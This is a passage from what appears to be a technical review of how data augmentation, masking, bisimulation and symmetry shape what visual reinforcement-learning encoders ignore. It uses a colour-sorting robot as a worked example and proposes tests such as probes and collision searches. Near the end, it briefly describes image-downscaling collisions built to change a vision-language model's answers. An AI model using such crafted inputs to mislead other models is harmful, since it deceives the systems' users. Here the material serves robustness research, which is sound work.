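Choosing how many pixels to keep is also difficult. SGQN usually keeps between 2 and 5 percent, which is 141 to 353 pixels of an 84-by-84 image. That is plenty for one small block but not for several large objects. SCPL also keeps a fixed share, and Sun and colleagues suggest making that share adaptive as a next step.

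Pham, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *DeGuV*, avoid computing the mask from the altered picture at all. Their robot has a camera that records both colour and depth. A small network M turns the depth image into a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the program multiplies the colour image by these numbers:

masked image = colour image × M(depth image)

Recolouring doesn't affect depth, so the original and the altered picture get the same mask. The critic's loss trains M, so the mask keeps a region if it helps to predict the reward. A contrastive loss also trains the encoder, but Pham and colleagues don't use it to train M.

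On four simulated robot tasks, DeGuV kept 82.5 percent of its training return when textures, colours and brightness changed. The next best method, CURL, kept 55.9 percent. In one task, DeGuV's masks left about 16 percent of the picture visible in both easy and hard scenes. MaDi, which computes its mask from the colour image, left 76 percent visible in the easy scenes and 54 percent in the hard ones, so its mask depended on the changes it was supposed to remove.

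The method needs a depth camera, and Pham and colleagues say the camera's noise is still a problem on real robots. Depth also doesn't reveal flat markings. A red disc painted on a table is as far from the camera as the wood around it, so M can find the disc only if it is always in the same place. But M can keep two balls of the same shape and leave the encoder to read their colours.

### Splitting the latent vector in two

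The method of Wang and colleagues, T2RD, doesn't try to sort pixels. Its encoder produces two vectors of 100 numbers, a content vector μ and a style vector σ, and the policy receives only μ. Write μ′ for the content of the altered image and z for the encoding of the original image before the split. Three losses shape the two vectors:

- ‖μ′ − μ‖² trains the encoder to give the altered image the same content as the original.
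- ‖D(μ′, σ) − z‖² trains a decoder D to rebuild z from the altered image's content and the original's style. If the altered colours leaked into μ′, they would conflict with the original colours in σ.
- ‖P(μ′, a) − μ₊‖² trains a network P to predict the content μ₊ of the next state from the current content and the action.

Wang and colleagues add the third loss because content can still be irrelevant. Their example is the robot's shadow, which remains after most colour changes. But the shadow moves with the robot, so P can predict it from the robot's posture and action, and the loss does little to remove it. The loss is better at removing things that change unpredictably, such as a background video.

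The table shows average scores on the five tasks with the hardest video backgrounds. The T2RD figure is the average of the scores that Wang and colleagues report, and the others come from Sun and colleagues.

| Method | How it limits what the agent uses | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SVEA | Augments the whole image | 467 |
| TLDA | Augments only pixels with little effect on the output | 331 |
| T2RD | Gives the policy only the content vector | 703 |
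| SGQN | Masks pixels with small gradients | 747 |
| SCPL | Masks them in altered images too | 853 |

TLDA does worse than plain SVEA. Wang and colleagues list higher scores for TLDA on two of the tasks, which raises its average to 389, still below SVEA's. TLDA may do worse because protecting the relevant pixels gives the agent too little practice with objects that look unfamiliar, or because its estimate of relevance is poor. T2RD had the best score of ten methods in 9 of the 15 combinations of task and test scene, but its average is below SGQN's because of a weak result on Walker Walk.

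T2RD also required the designer to choose augmentations. When spinning an object with a finger against the hardest backgrounds, it scored 227 after training with random convolution alone, 464 with photograph overlays alone, and 833 with one of the two chosen at random for each batch. The same mixture raised SVEA's score from 335 to 650. Ma, Zhang and colleagues had earlier found no gain from combining augmentations, but they measured how fast agents learn in familiar scenes. Here the mixture prepared the agent for changes in both colour and background.

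Wang and colleagues concede that T2RD may discard crucial information when the task depends on appearance, as when a robot navigates by the texture of the terrain. An augmentation that scrambles texture leads the encoder to encode texture in the style vector, which the policy can't access.

### Grouping states by reward and what follows

Bisimulation starts from the environment instead of a list of alterations. Earlier it served as a test of whether two states can share a group. A *bisimulation metric* turns the test into a distance:

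d(s₁, s₂) = maxₐ [ |r(s₁, a) − r(s₂, a)| + γ W(P(·|s₁, a), P(·|s₂, a)) ]

W is the Wasserstein distance between the two probability distributions over next states. It is the smallest average distance, measured with d, that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If each action has only one possible outcome, W is the distance d between the two next states.

Suppose that picking up a red key gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, and picking up a blue key gives −1. The two states are then 2 apart. If the agent has to carry the key for ten steps before its colour matters, they are still about 1.81 apart, with a discount factor of 0.99. Two pictures of one scene under different skies have a distance of 0, since no reward or outcome depends on the sky. The metric also limits how much the best achievable return V* can differ:

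|V*(s₁) − V*(s₂)| ≤ d(s₁, s₂)

An encoder that reproduced d in its latent space could therefore merge only states of equal value. Its latent distances would also have a definite meaning, which augmentations alone can't give them. Sun and colleagues describe DBC, a method that trains an encoder to approximate d.

The drawback is that this method depends entirely on the rewards. If a robot has never completed its task and every recorded reward is 0, then d = 0 for every pair of states satisfies the formula, so the formula doesn't require the encoder to keep any information. An encoder trained for one reward may also have dropped information necessary for the next task.

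Predicting rewards and next states is a looser way of using the same information. In Sun and colleagues' ablations, adding only these predictions to SAC, for both original and altered images, raised the average score with video backgrounds from 145 to 403. Wang and colleagues argue that T2RD's losses, together with SAC's, approximate the bisimulation metric, and they derive a bound on the error in Q. But the derivation assumes that the approximation is good, and none of T2RD's losses compares the distance between two states with the difference in their rewards.

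### A separate latent space for each augmentation

All the methods so far permanently discard some information, or at least hide it from the policy. Zou and colleagues took a milder approach in PICA-WAM, aligning only the action stream and leaving the video stream free to track lighting. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the encoder several output spaces. One is invariant to all the augmentations, and each of the others stays sensitive to one of them.

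When the augmentations are rotation and recolouring, the program makes a query view and three keys from each photograph. One key has its own random angle and colours, one shares the query's angle, and one shares its colours. In the colour space, the positive pair is the query and the key with the same colours. The loss pushes the query away from other photographs and from views of the *same* photograph in other colours. This space therefore has to encode colour while ignoring rotation. The rotation space has to encode rotation while ignoring colour. The shared layers below the spaces have to keep enough information for all of them.

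Xiao and colleagues tested what an ordinary contrastive encoder loses by training a simple classifier to predict, from the encoder's output, which of four angles a photograph had been rotated to. Guessing would give 25 percent accuracy. The classifier reached 61.1 percent when the encoder had trained without rotation, but only 43.3 percent when it had trained with rotation. With separate spaces, accuracy was 65.2 percent, although the encoder had trained on the same rotations. Object recognition accuracy changed by less than two percentage points in either direction.

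An ordinary encoder trained with colour changes reached 36.7 percent accuracy on 200 species of birds, which often differ in colour. An encoder with separate spaces for colour and rotation reached 39.6 percent, but it was also trained with an extra augmentation, so separate spaces may not explain the whole gain. A cleaner comparison uses one encoder, trained with changes of colour, rotation and texture, and varies which spaces the classifier can use. The table shows this encoder's accuracy in percent on 1,010 species of plants and animals, and on everyday photographs degraded by noise, blur or bad weather.

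| Spaces available to the classifier | Species | Spoiled photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the one that ignores all three | 38.5 | 48.0 |
| That one and the colour space | 42.9 | 47.1 |
| That one and the rotation space | 41.4 | 52.6 |
| That one and the texture space | 43.0 | 44.1 |
| All four | 45.9 | 48.0 |

Texture helps in identifying species but hurts in classifying photographs where noise and blur have corrupted it. One encoder can serve both tasks if the classifier uses a different embedding space for each.

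A robot's designer could use the spaces the same way for latent-distance rewards, including the colour space only for goals that depend on colour. Xiao and colleagues tested only image classification, so we don't know how well this would work with an agent. Each augmentation also adds another view to encode for every image, and someone still has to choose the spaces for each goal.

### Changing the action along with the image

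When Jiang and colleagues moved a target in the images but did not change the recorded actions, their robot performed slightly worse. If the augmentation also corrects the actions, the altered examples are accurate, and the encoder has to keep the target's position because the correct action depends on it.

The usual version rotates the whole scene and every action by the same angle. Lin, Rojas and Au (2025), in *Multi-Group Equivariant Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning in Robot Manipulation*, go further and invent new routes to the same grasp. They divide a recorded attempt at the moment when the gripper is about to touch the object. Everything from then on stays as it was. For the approach, the program chooses new movements and works backwards to find where the object must have been:

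new position = recorded position − Δ Σⱼ (aⱼ − āⱼ)

Positions are relative to the gripper. The aⱼ are the recorded movements from the current step until contact, the āⱼ are the new ones, and Δ converts both into distances. Suppose the gripper reached a block 3 centimetres to its right by moving right 1 centimetre three times. If the new movements are three 1-centimetre steps forward, the formula places the block 3 centimetres in front of the gripper. The new movements then bring the gripper to the block, as the recorded ones did.

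Lin and colleagues leave the contact phase unchanged because a small change there can make an object slip, depending on friction and other factors the program has no information about. During the approach, nothing touches the object, so the outcome of a movement is predictable.

One test of the method used a surgical robot that has to pick up a needle. Agents trained in simulation and then made 20 attempts on the real robot. With ten demonstrations, the agent succeeded 15 percent of the time without the augmentation and 70 percent with it. Reaching 70 percent without the augmentation took 1,000 demonstrations and 116 hours of training, compared with ten demonstrations and 48 hours with it.

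The method needs separate three-dimensional points for the gripper and each object, because the program has to move them independently. The designer also has to specify when contact begins, which Lin and colleagues did using the gripper's height or a fixed number of steps. They haven't extended the approach to environments with random outcomes or to tasks in which the robot makes and breaks contact several times.

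### Finding where a symmetry fails

A symmetry can hold nearly everywhere and fail in a few places. On an open grid, rotating the agent, the goal and the agent's move by 90 degrees produces an equivalent situation, but a wall in one spot breaks this equivalence. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) studies how much such an exception harms an agent whose network has the rotation symmetry built in.

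The network has to treat all four rotated versions of a move alike. If the wall blocks one of the four, the symmetric description of the grid is an average in which the move fails a quarter of the time in all four places. It is wrong about the blocked move, and also wrong about three moves that nothing blocks. Chang and colleagues bound the error that this causes in a single update of the value of action a in state s:

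δ(s, a) = ε_R + 2γ V_max ε_P

Here ε_R is the error in the reward, ε_P is the error in the probabilities of the next states, and V_max is the largest possible value. In the example, ε_P is 0.75 for the blocked move and 0.25 for the other three.

The error doesn't stay there. The critic's target for a neighbouring state contains γ times the wrong value, the target for the next neighbour contains γ² times it, and so on. If every step on a path adds an error of up to δ, the total is at most δ(1 + γ + γ² + …), which gives the bound

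|Q_true − Q_symmetric| ≤ max δ / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor of 0.99, a one-step error can grow a hundredfold in the worst case. The bound is very loose. For rewards between −1 and 1, V_max is 100, so an ε_P of 0.01 gives a bound of 198, even though no two values can differ by more than 200.

To limit the error, Chang and colleagues train two critics, one with the symmetry and one without, and a gate that selects between them for each state and action. Two more networks, one with the symmetry built in and one unconstrained, predict what happens after a single step. Both can learn the correct prediction in open space, but at the wall the symmetric network can represent only the average, so their predictions differ. The method labels unusually large differences as broken symmetry and trains the gate on these labels. If the gate finds every place where the symmetry is broken, the bound on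 the error falls to zero.

As the number of obstacles in the grid increased, the strictly symmetric agent's scores dropped quickly, while the gated agent's held up. On a simulated arm that had to reach a given position and orientation, the strict version became unstable and the gated one had the best return. In a swimming task with nearly exact symmetry, the strict version did slightly better. The additional networks slow training. If gravity breaks the symmetry almost everywhere, the gate selects the ordinary critic nearly all the time.

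These agents received coordinates rather than images, which Chang and colleagues leave for later work. A comparable check for image augmentations could use one network to predict rewards from recoloured images and another to predict them from the originals. A large disagreement about a key would suggest that its colour matters. But the gate depends on real experience with both versions of a situation. If an agent has never seen a blue key, it has no data that could reveal the mistake of treating one as red.

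### When the reward comes from the same encoder

Most of these methods use the reward to determine what is relevant, but a latent-distance reward can be useless for this. Once hue rotation has merged the red and blue blocks in the reward's encoder, the critic's value no longer depends on colour, so the gradients and DeGuV's mask can show where the block is but not that its colour matters. If both blocks also behave alike, the bisimulation distance between them is 0. The predictions of two reward networks would also match, because both networks would have learned from the same false rewards.

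A bandit search can do harm. In the example of the two blocks, it would pick hue rotation because of its higher return. It could also favour an augmentation only because it shrinks the latent space. Suppose the penalty at each step is the latent distance to the goal, and the penalties in one attempt add up to 20 points. Another augmentation that halves every distance would reduce the total to 10 points for the same behaviour, and the search would count this as an improvement.

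Dropping the augmentation later doesn't restore the lost colour information if the designer has already frozen the reward's encoder. Separate latent spaces avoid this loss because they keep colour without a reward, as long as the designer includes the colour space when computing the distance. To choose augmentations well, a search must use a score that they can't alter, such as the reading from the colour sensor in the tray.

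## Can the list of augmentations be checked as part of the goal specification?

However a designer chooses the augmentations, the result is a short list of operations and their ranges. A person can read this list but not an encoder's weights. In the appendix of the DrQ paper, Kostrikov and colleagues write the random shift in one line of code, whereas the smallest encoder they tested has 220,000 weights.

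A reward function expresses which outcomes the designer wants. The list of augmentations expresses which differences between images the designer considers irrelevant to those outcomes, so it belongs to the statement of the goal. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (2021) gives this idea an exact form. Write x ~ x⁺ if the designer treats two images as equivalent. If the task is to predict some quantity Y, the equivalence suits the task when

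p(Y | x) = p(Y | x⁺) whenever x ~ x⁺

Random recolouring suits counting blocks but not sorting them by colour, so a list of augmentations has to specify the tasks it is meant for.

Getting the list right is hard. *Learning to Compose Domain-Specific Transformations for Data Augmentation* (2017) argues that assuming every alteration preserves the label puts "a large burden of precise specification on the user", and that many augmentations in use violate this assumption. The paper instead assumes that an alteration may ruin an image but will not turn it into an image of another class. A hue rotation that makes a red block look blue violates even this weaker assumption.

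### An entry for a robot that sorts by colour

Suppose a robot takes blocks from a grey table and drops them into a red, an orange or a blue bin. It earns 1 point for the right bin and loses 1 for a wrong one. The lamps change colour slightly as they warm up, so the designer wants the robot to tolerate small changes of hue. Hue is an angle on the colour wheel, with red at 0 degrees, orange at about 30 and blue at 240. The designer could document the augmentation like this:

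| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Transformation | Rotate the hue of every pixel by one random angle, the same for all frames in a stack |
| Range | Up to 8 degrees in either direction |
| Difference declared irrelevant | Small changes of tint, such as those from a lamp warming up |
| Tasks for which this is false | Sorting colours that are 16 degrees apart or less; matching a paint sample |
| What must survive | Which bin each block belongs in |
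| Test before training | Repaint blocks in the simulator by up to 8 degrees and check that the same bin still earns the point |
| Tests after training | Read the right bin from the latent vector with a probe; search for red and orange blocks with nearly the same vector |

The range depends on the hues of the blocks. If worn paint spreads the red blocks' hues from −5 to 5 degrees and the orange ones' from 25 to 35, the closest red and orange blocks are 20 degrees apart. Rotations of 10 degrees could make their pictures identical, because the grey table has no hue to reveal the rotation. With a limit of 8 degrees, the altered red blocks reach 13 degrees at most and the altered orange ones start at 17.

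A reader who knows the task can sometimes find a mistake without running anything. For example, the rotation of up to 180 degrees that made a robot arm confuse red and blue balls would immediately look wrong in such a table. But the listed range has to match the code. Kostrikov and colleagues describe a brightness change of up to 20 percent in their appendix, while the code printed with it allows only 10 percent.

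### Before training

The designer can test the entry in a simulator before training an agent. For each of several hundred states, a program shifts the block's hue by up to 8 degrees and tries all three bins with both the original and the repainted block. The entry fails if the bin with the highest reward changes. Each attempt has to run until the robot drops the block, because lifting it earns nothing whatever its colour. Replaying a successful delivery to the red bin with the block repainted orange would change the reward from 1 to −1.

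An altered picture can have several physical causes. A red block may look slightly orange because it is under a warm lamp or because its paint is slightly orange. If the designer changes only the lamp, even a 30-degree hue rotation passes the test, because the block still belongs in the red bin. But the picture also looks like an orange block under an ordinary lamp, so the test has to include every cause that could occur on the real table.

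The measures that Chang and colleagues use for broken symmetries can express the size of a failure. They average the reward over all transformed versions of a situation and take the difference from the true reward:

ε_R(s, a) = |R(s, a) − average of R(gs, ga) over all transformations g|

Suppose an augmentation gives each block one of the three colours at random. Dropping a red block in the red bin earns 1, but the average reward over the three colours is (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −1/3, so the difference, ε_R, is 4/3. The corresponding measure for the next state, ε_P, is 0 because colour doesn't affect how a block moves. Chang and colleagues count a symmetry as preserved at a state and action only if both measures are 0.

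The reliability of a clean result depends on how many states were checked and which ones. If an entry is false in 1 percent of states, a check of 100 random states will miss the fault 37 percent of the time, and a check of 300 will miss it 5 percent of the time. Random sampling can easily miss rare but important situations, so these need to be included deliberately.

Without a simulator, the designer can run part of the test on recorded experience. Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel (2021), in *Expert-Guided Symmetry Detection in Markov Decision Processes*, start with a transformation that an expert proposes, such as mirroring a cart that balances a pole and exchanging its left and right pushes. Their program then checks it in four steps:

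1. Estimate how densely the recorded transitions (s, a, s′) fill the space of possible transitions.
2. Set a threshold at a low quantile of the density among the recorded transitions.
3. Transform every recorded transition and count the share whose density exceeds the threshold.
4. If the share is large enough, accept the symmetry and add the transformed transitions to the data.

Angelotti and colleagues check only the environment's dynamics, not the reward. Red and blue blocks fall the same way, so their test would accept a full hue rotation for the sorting robot. The test could also reject a real symmetry if the recordings contain few of the mirrored situations, which is when the additional data would help most.

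A further test uses only the data. In *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) transform a random half of a dataset and train a small network to tell the transformed half from the rest. If the transformation doesn't change the overall distribution of images, the network can do no better than 50 percent accuracy. If every photograph is upright and the augmentation rotates it by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees at random, the best possible accuracy is 87.5 percent, because a quarter of the "rotated" photographs haven't moved. Lawrence and colleagues found strong preferred orientations in several standard collections of molecules, materials and three-dimensional objects.

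Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the augmentation is right. High accuracy may only mean that the altered images are unusual, and methods that assume symmetry still helped on some of these datasets. Accuracy can also be low when the augmentation is wrong. Suppose half of the sorting robot's blocks are red and half are blue, in similar positions. Swapping the two colours changes the correct bin for every block, but no network can distinguish the resulting dataset from the original.

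The second measure that Lawrence and colleagues propose would catch this mistake. It depends on how well the information that the augmentation scrambles predicts the label:

t = loss after random transformation / loss on the original data

In their experiments, that information is an object's orientation. For the sorting robot, it would be colour. On the original data, colour predicts the right bin almost perfectly, so the loss is close to zero. If the program swaps colours at random but keeps the recorded bins, colour no longer predicts the bin and the loss rises to about 0.69. The ratio is then very large, so the designer can tell that the augmentation would destroy useful information.

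These tests require the designer to specify the transformation exactly. For a mirror image, that includes the line of reflection, which may be tilted if the camera is. *A bootstrap approach for testing invariance under parameterized group actions* (2026) covers the case where the line is unknown and must be estimated from the same data used for the test. Like the classifier test, this method tests the distribution of the data, not the reward.

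### Pairs and probes

After training, the designer can check what the encoder ignores. One way, used in the PICA-WAM study, is to render a single state twice. Here, the designer would use a warm lamp for one image and a cool lamp for the other. The distance between the two latent vectors should be small compared with the distance between the vectors for a red block and an orange block in the same place.

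*Post-Training Augmentation Invariance* (2025) offers a related measure, the share of altered images whose nearest unaltered neighbour in the latent space belongs to another class. For the sorting robot, this would include an altered picture of a red block that lands closest to an unaltered picture of an orange one. The paper treats such near-collisions as the main obstacle to making an existing encoder more invariant, since exact collisions are less common.

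The condition the designer wants also has a compact form. *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), on networks that break a model's internal state into separate features, writes it as

Stab(G, F) ∩ E = {e}

G is the set of possible changes, and Stab(G, F) contains the changes that leave the output of the encoder F unchanged. E contains the changes that the task requires the encoder to register, and e is no change. The encoder may ignore many changes, but none in E. A trained network's responses vary in strength, so the paper also considers the weakest ones, which an average could hide. For example, if repainting a red block orange moves the latent vector by 1 in 99 scenes and by 0 in the hundredth, the average response is still 0.99.

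Probes test whether the variables that must survive are still in the latent vector, and the results can differ from what the list of augmentations would lead a reader to expect. Von Kügelgen and colleagues trained contrastive encoders with different augmentations on rendered pictures of seven kinds of object, then tried to predict each factor behind a picture from its latent vector. In the table, a score of 1 is perfect. Guessing the kind of object scores about 0.14, and for the other factors 0 means no useful prediction.

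| Augmentation | Kind of object | Object position | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Rotation by quarter and half turns | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

A designer who listed only small crops would have declared position irrelevant, but the encoder also lost information about the kind of object. This is probably because every crop of a picture shares its background colour, which is enough to match the two views. Adding colour distortion removed this shortcut, so the encoder had to recognise the object. The encoder also recovered much of the object's position, although the crops still varied it. The augmentations in a list therefore interact, and a designer has to test them together. These encoders learned without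 rewards, and training with a critic's loss might have preserved more information.

Probing an encoder takes much less time than training an agent. In their study of light-weight probing, Zhang and colleagues froze encoders that had learned from recorded Atari play and trained only a linear layer on top. One probe predicted whether a frame came with a reward, and the other predicted the action of a fully trained agent. Each used 100,000 frames per game, with a fifth held out for testing. A reward probe took 10 minutes, while training an agent on the same hardware took 8 to 12 hours. Agents also need many repeated runs because their scores vary so much.

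The team compared nine encoders on nine games. Reward probes scored between 52.7 and 70.3 on a 100-point scale that penalizes both missed rewards and false alarms. Encoders with higher reward probe scores generally produced better agents, and the rank correlation was statistically significant. Action probe scores were less closely related to agent performance, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.39 for two summaries of the agents' scores. When an encoder was trained like SGI's but without the action loss, it partially collapsed, and its reward probe score fell from 57.3 to 25.9.

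Small differences in probe scores mean little. Two encoders with reward-probe scores of 67.4 and 67.7 led to agents that scored 0.50 and 0.83, where 1 is human performance. Zhang and colleagues warn that the reward probe can't rank encoders if the reward is too easy to predict, and that probing requires either known rewards or expert actions. All nine encoders used the same augmentations, so the study doesn't show that probes can rank lists of augmentations. With a latent-distance reward, the probe needs labels from another source, such as a colour sensor.

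Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified Interface Aliases* that a failed probe is ambiguous too, because the information may be missing or the probe may be too weak to find it. They ran two controls on their own probe. It scored 0.9999 on a fact they knew was present and 0.52 on random labels, where guessing would score 0.5. The designer of the sorting robot could run the same controls, using the position of a block as the known fact and shuffled bins as the random labels.

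### Searching for different states with one encoding

Probes cover the variables on the designer's list. A search for collisions can find others, because it starts from pairs of states that call for different actions and looks for those with nearly the same latent vector. Researchers have studied such pairs mostly in image classifiers. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, define an *invariance-based adversarial example* as an altered input x* for which

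G(x*) = G(x) but o(x*) ≠ o(x)

G is the output of the network or of one of its layers, and o is the correct judgement, such as a person's. The more familiar kind of adversarial example is the reverse, where a tiny change that a person would ignore alters the network's answer.

To produce such inputs, the team built a classifier that can run backwards. It turns a photograph into a list of as many numbers as the photograph has pixel values, uses 1,000 of them to decide among 1,000 classes, and ignores the rest. The team combined the 1,000 deciding numbers from one photograph with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first. The classifier's error rate was 29.5 percent, compared with 30.4 percent for ResNet18, a standard network. The team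 got similar results with ResNet152, which can't run backwards, by adjusting the pixels of one photograph until the network's outputs approximately matched those for another.

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute excessive invariance to the usual classification loss. A network can lower this loss by relying on a few highly predictive features, and the loss does not reward it for using everything that distinguishes the classes. Excessive invariance can therefore arise without a bad augmentation. In the invertible network, the missing information was still present in the numbers the classifier ignored, so a probe on all the numbers could have recovered it.

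Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, examined classifiers designed to give the same answer after any small change to an image's pixels. This design treats all small changes as irrelevant, including changes to the few pixels that turn an 8 into a 3. The team made such changes to 100 handwritten digits and asked 40 people to label the results. When the changes affected only a few pixels, people's most common answer was a new digit for 55 of the 100. On those images, an ordinary classifier agreed with the people 54 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for one designed to withstand changes to a few pixels. Both classifiers were right on 99 percent of unaltered digits.

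The result supports the warning, but the robust classifiers varied. With about 55 images, the gap between 54 and 38 percent is about nine images. Another robust classifier reached 58 percent, slightly above the ordinary classifier's 54. Two others, trained on adversarially altered digits, the method closest to data augmentation, reached 56 and 27 percent, although the changes here were larger than those two were meant to withstand.

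For the sorting robot, searching simulated scenes would be more useful than searching arbitrary pixel patterns, many of which will never occur. The designer could render 10,000 scenes, encode them, and search the roughly 50 million pairs for those with close latent vectors but different best bins. The program could then move the blocks and lamps in the closest of these pairs to bring their vectors closer still. Finding such a pair proves that there is a problem, but there could still be one if the search finds nothing.

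### Invariances outside the list

Some of the strongest invariances come from preprocessing and never appear in the list of augmentations. Kostrikov and colleagues list the conversion to grey and the reduction to 84 by 84 pixels separately from data augmentation in their settings for Atari games, although both steps remove information from every picture the agent sees. With the standard weights for red, green and blue light, a pure red and a medium blue (0, 80 and 255 on the three channels) both become grey level 76. A robot with this filter couldn't sort blocks of those two colours by colour, whatever hue rotations its designer had chosen.

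The same settings limit every reward to between −1 and 1. An event worth 10 points and one worth 200 both count as 1, so the designer has also declared the difference between those rewards irrelevant.

Jacobsen and colleagues give a simple example of a preprocessing step that removes too much. Turning every pixel of a handwritten digit either black or white can make a 1 and a 4 identical, even though a person sees two different digits in the originals. Most digit images are already nearly black and white, so ordinary tests wouldn't reveal the problem.

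Shrinking an image can do the same. Cakiroglu and colleagues searched for changes that disappear when an image is reduced to the size expected by a model that answers questions about images. With one common method of halving an image, adding 1, −3, 3 and −1 times some brightness to four neighbouring columns leaves the smaller image unchanged. They used such patterns to draw marks that changed the right answer to a question, for example from two marks to three. All 45 image pairs they constructed for three models became identical after preprocessing, and none of the 147 controls did.

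If the inputs are identical, no later layer can tell the two images apart, but if they are only similar, some network could still use the small difference. Exact collisions are rare in ordinary pictures. After 200 benchmark images were resized to a suitable size, pairs could be built from 48 of them, and the marks were clearly legible in only 8.

A pretrained encoder brings its own invariances. *Same Space or Not* (2026) tested 17 such encoders on sets of four views, one of which showed an altered scene. The test picked the view whose encoding was least similar to the other three. This was the altered view only about 19 to 22 percent of the time, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. When the alteration swapped two objects, encoders from the widely used CLIP family were right less than 10 percent of the time. Apparently a new camera angle changed the encodings more than swapping the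 objects did. A probe might still be able to recover the arrangement from the encodings, but a latent-distance reward built on them would barely depend on it.

The network's design and its training data have similar effects. Jacobsen and colleagues note that a layer can merge different inputs when it skips pixels or replaces all negative numbers with zero. If colour always goes with shape in the training data, the encoder doesn't have to keep colour.

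### Testing a partial statement

The list of augmentations is therefore an incomplete statement of what an agent will ignore, but a designer can still check whether each entry is true. Whether a hue change of 8 degrees ever changes the correct bin doesn't depend on what else the encoder ignores. The designer can also add the missing items in the same format. The entry for conversion to grey would give the range as "always", and the tasks for which it is false would include any that depend on colour.

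Tests after training examine the encoder itself, so they can detect lost information whatever the cause. If a probe can't distinguish red from orange, the designer can remove the hue rotation, the grey filter and the pretrained weights one at a time to find out why. The search for collisions can detect this loss of colour information only if the simulator varies colour.

Safety engineering has a precedent for treating invariances as requirements. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), which adapts a road-vehicle safety standard to machine learning, proposes *partial specifications*, formal conditions that cover only part of what a system should do. Engineers could use them to generate training examples. If falling snow shouldn't change the correct output, adding snow to pictures gives new examples with known answers. The augmentation then follows from the written requirement.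 *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* (2022) also starts from an invariance that the designer has stated, and derives from it how often to apply each alteration during training.

The full sequence of written entry, simulator test, probes and search for collisions combines tools from separate lines of research. None of these works applies the whole sequence to one agent, so its reliability is unknown. A trial could add false entries to the lists of agents whose tasks are well understood, then count how many false entries each test catches and how many true entries it rejects.
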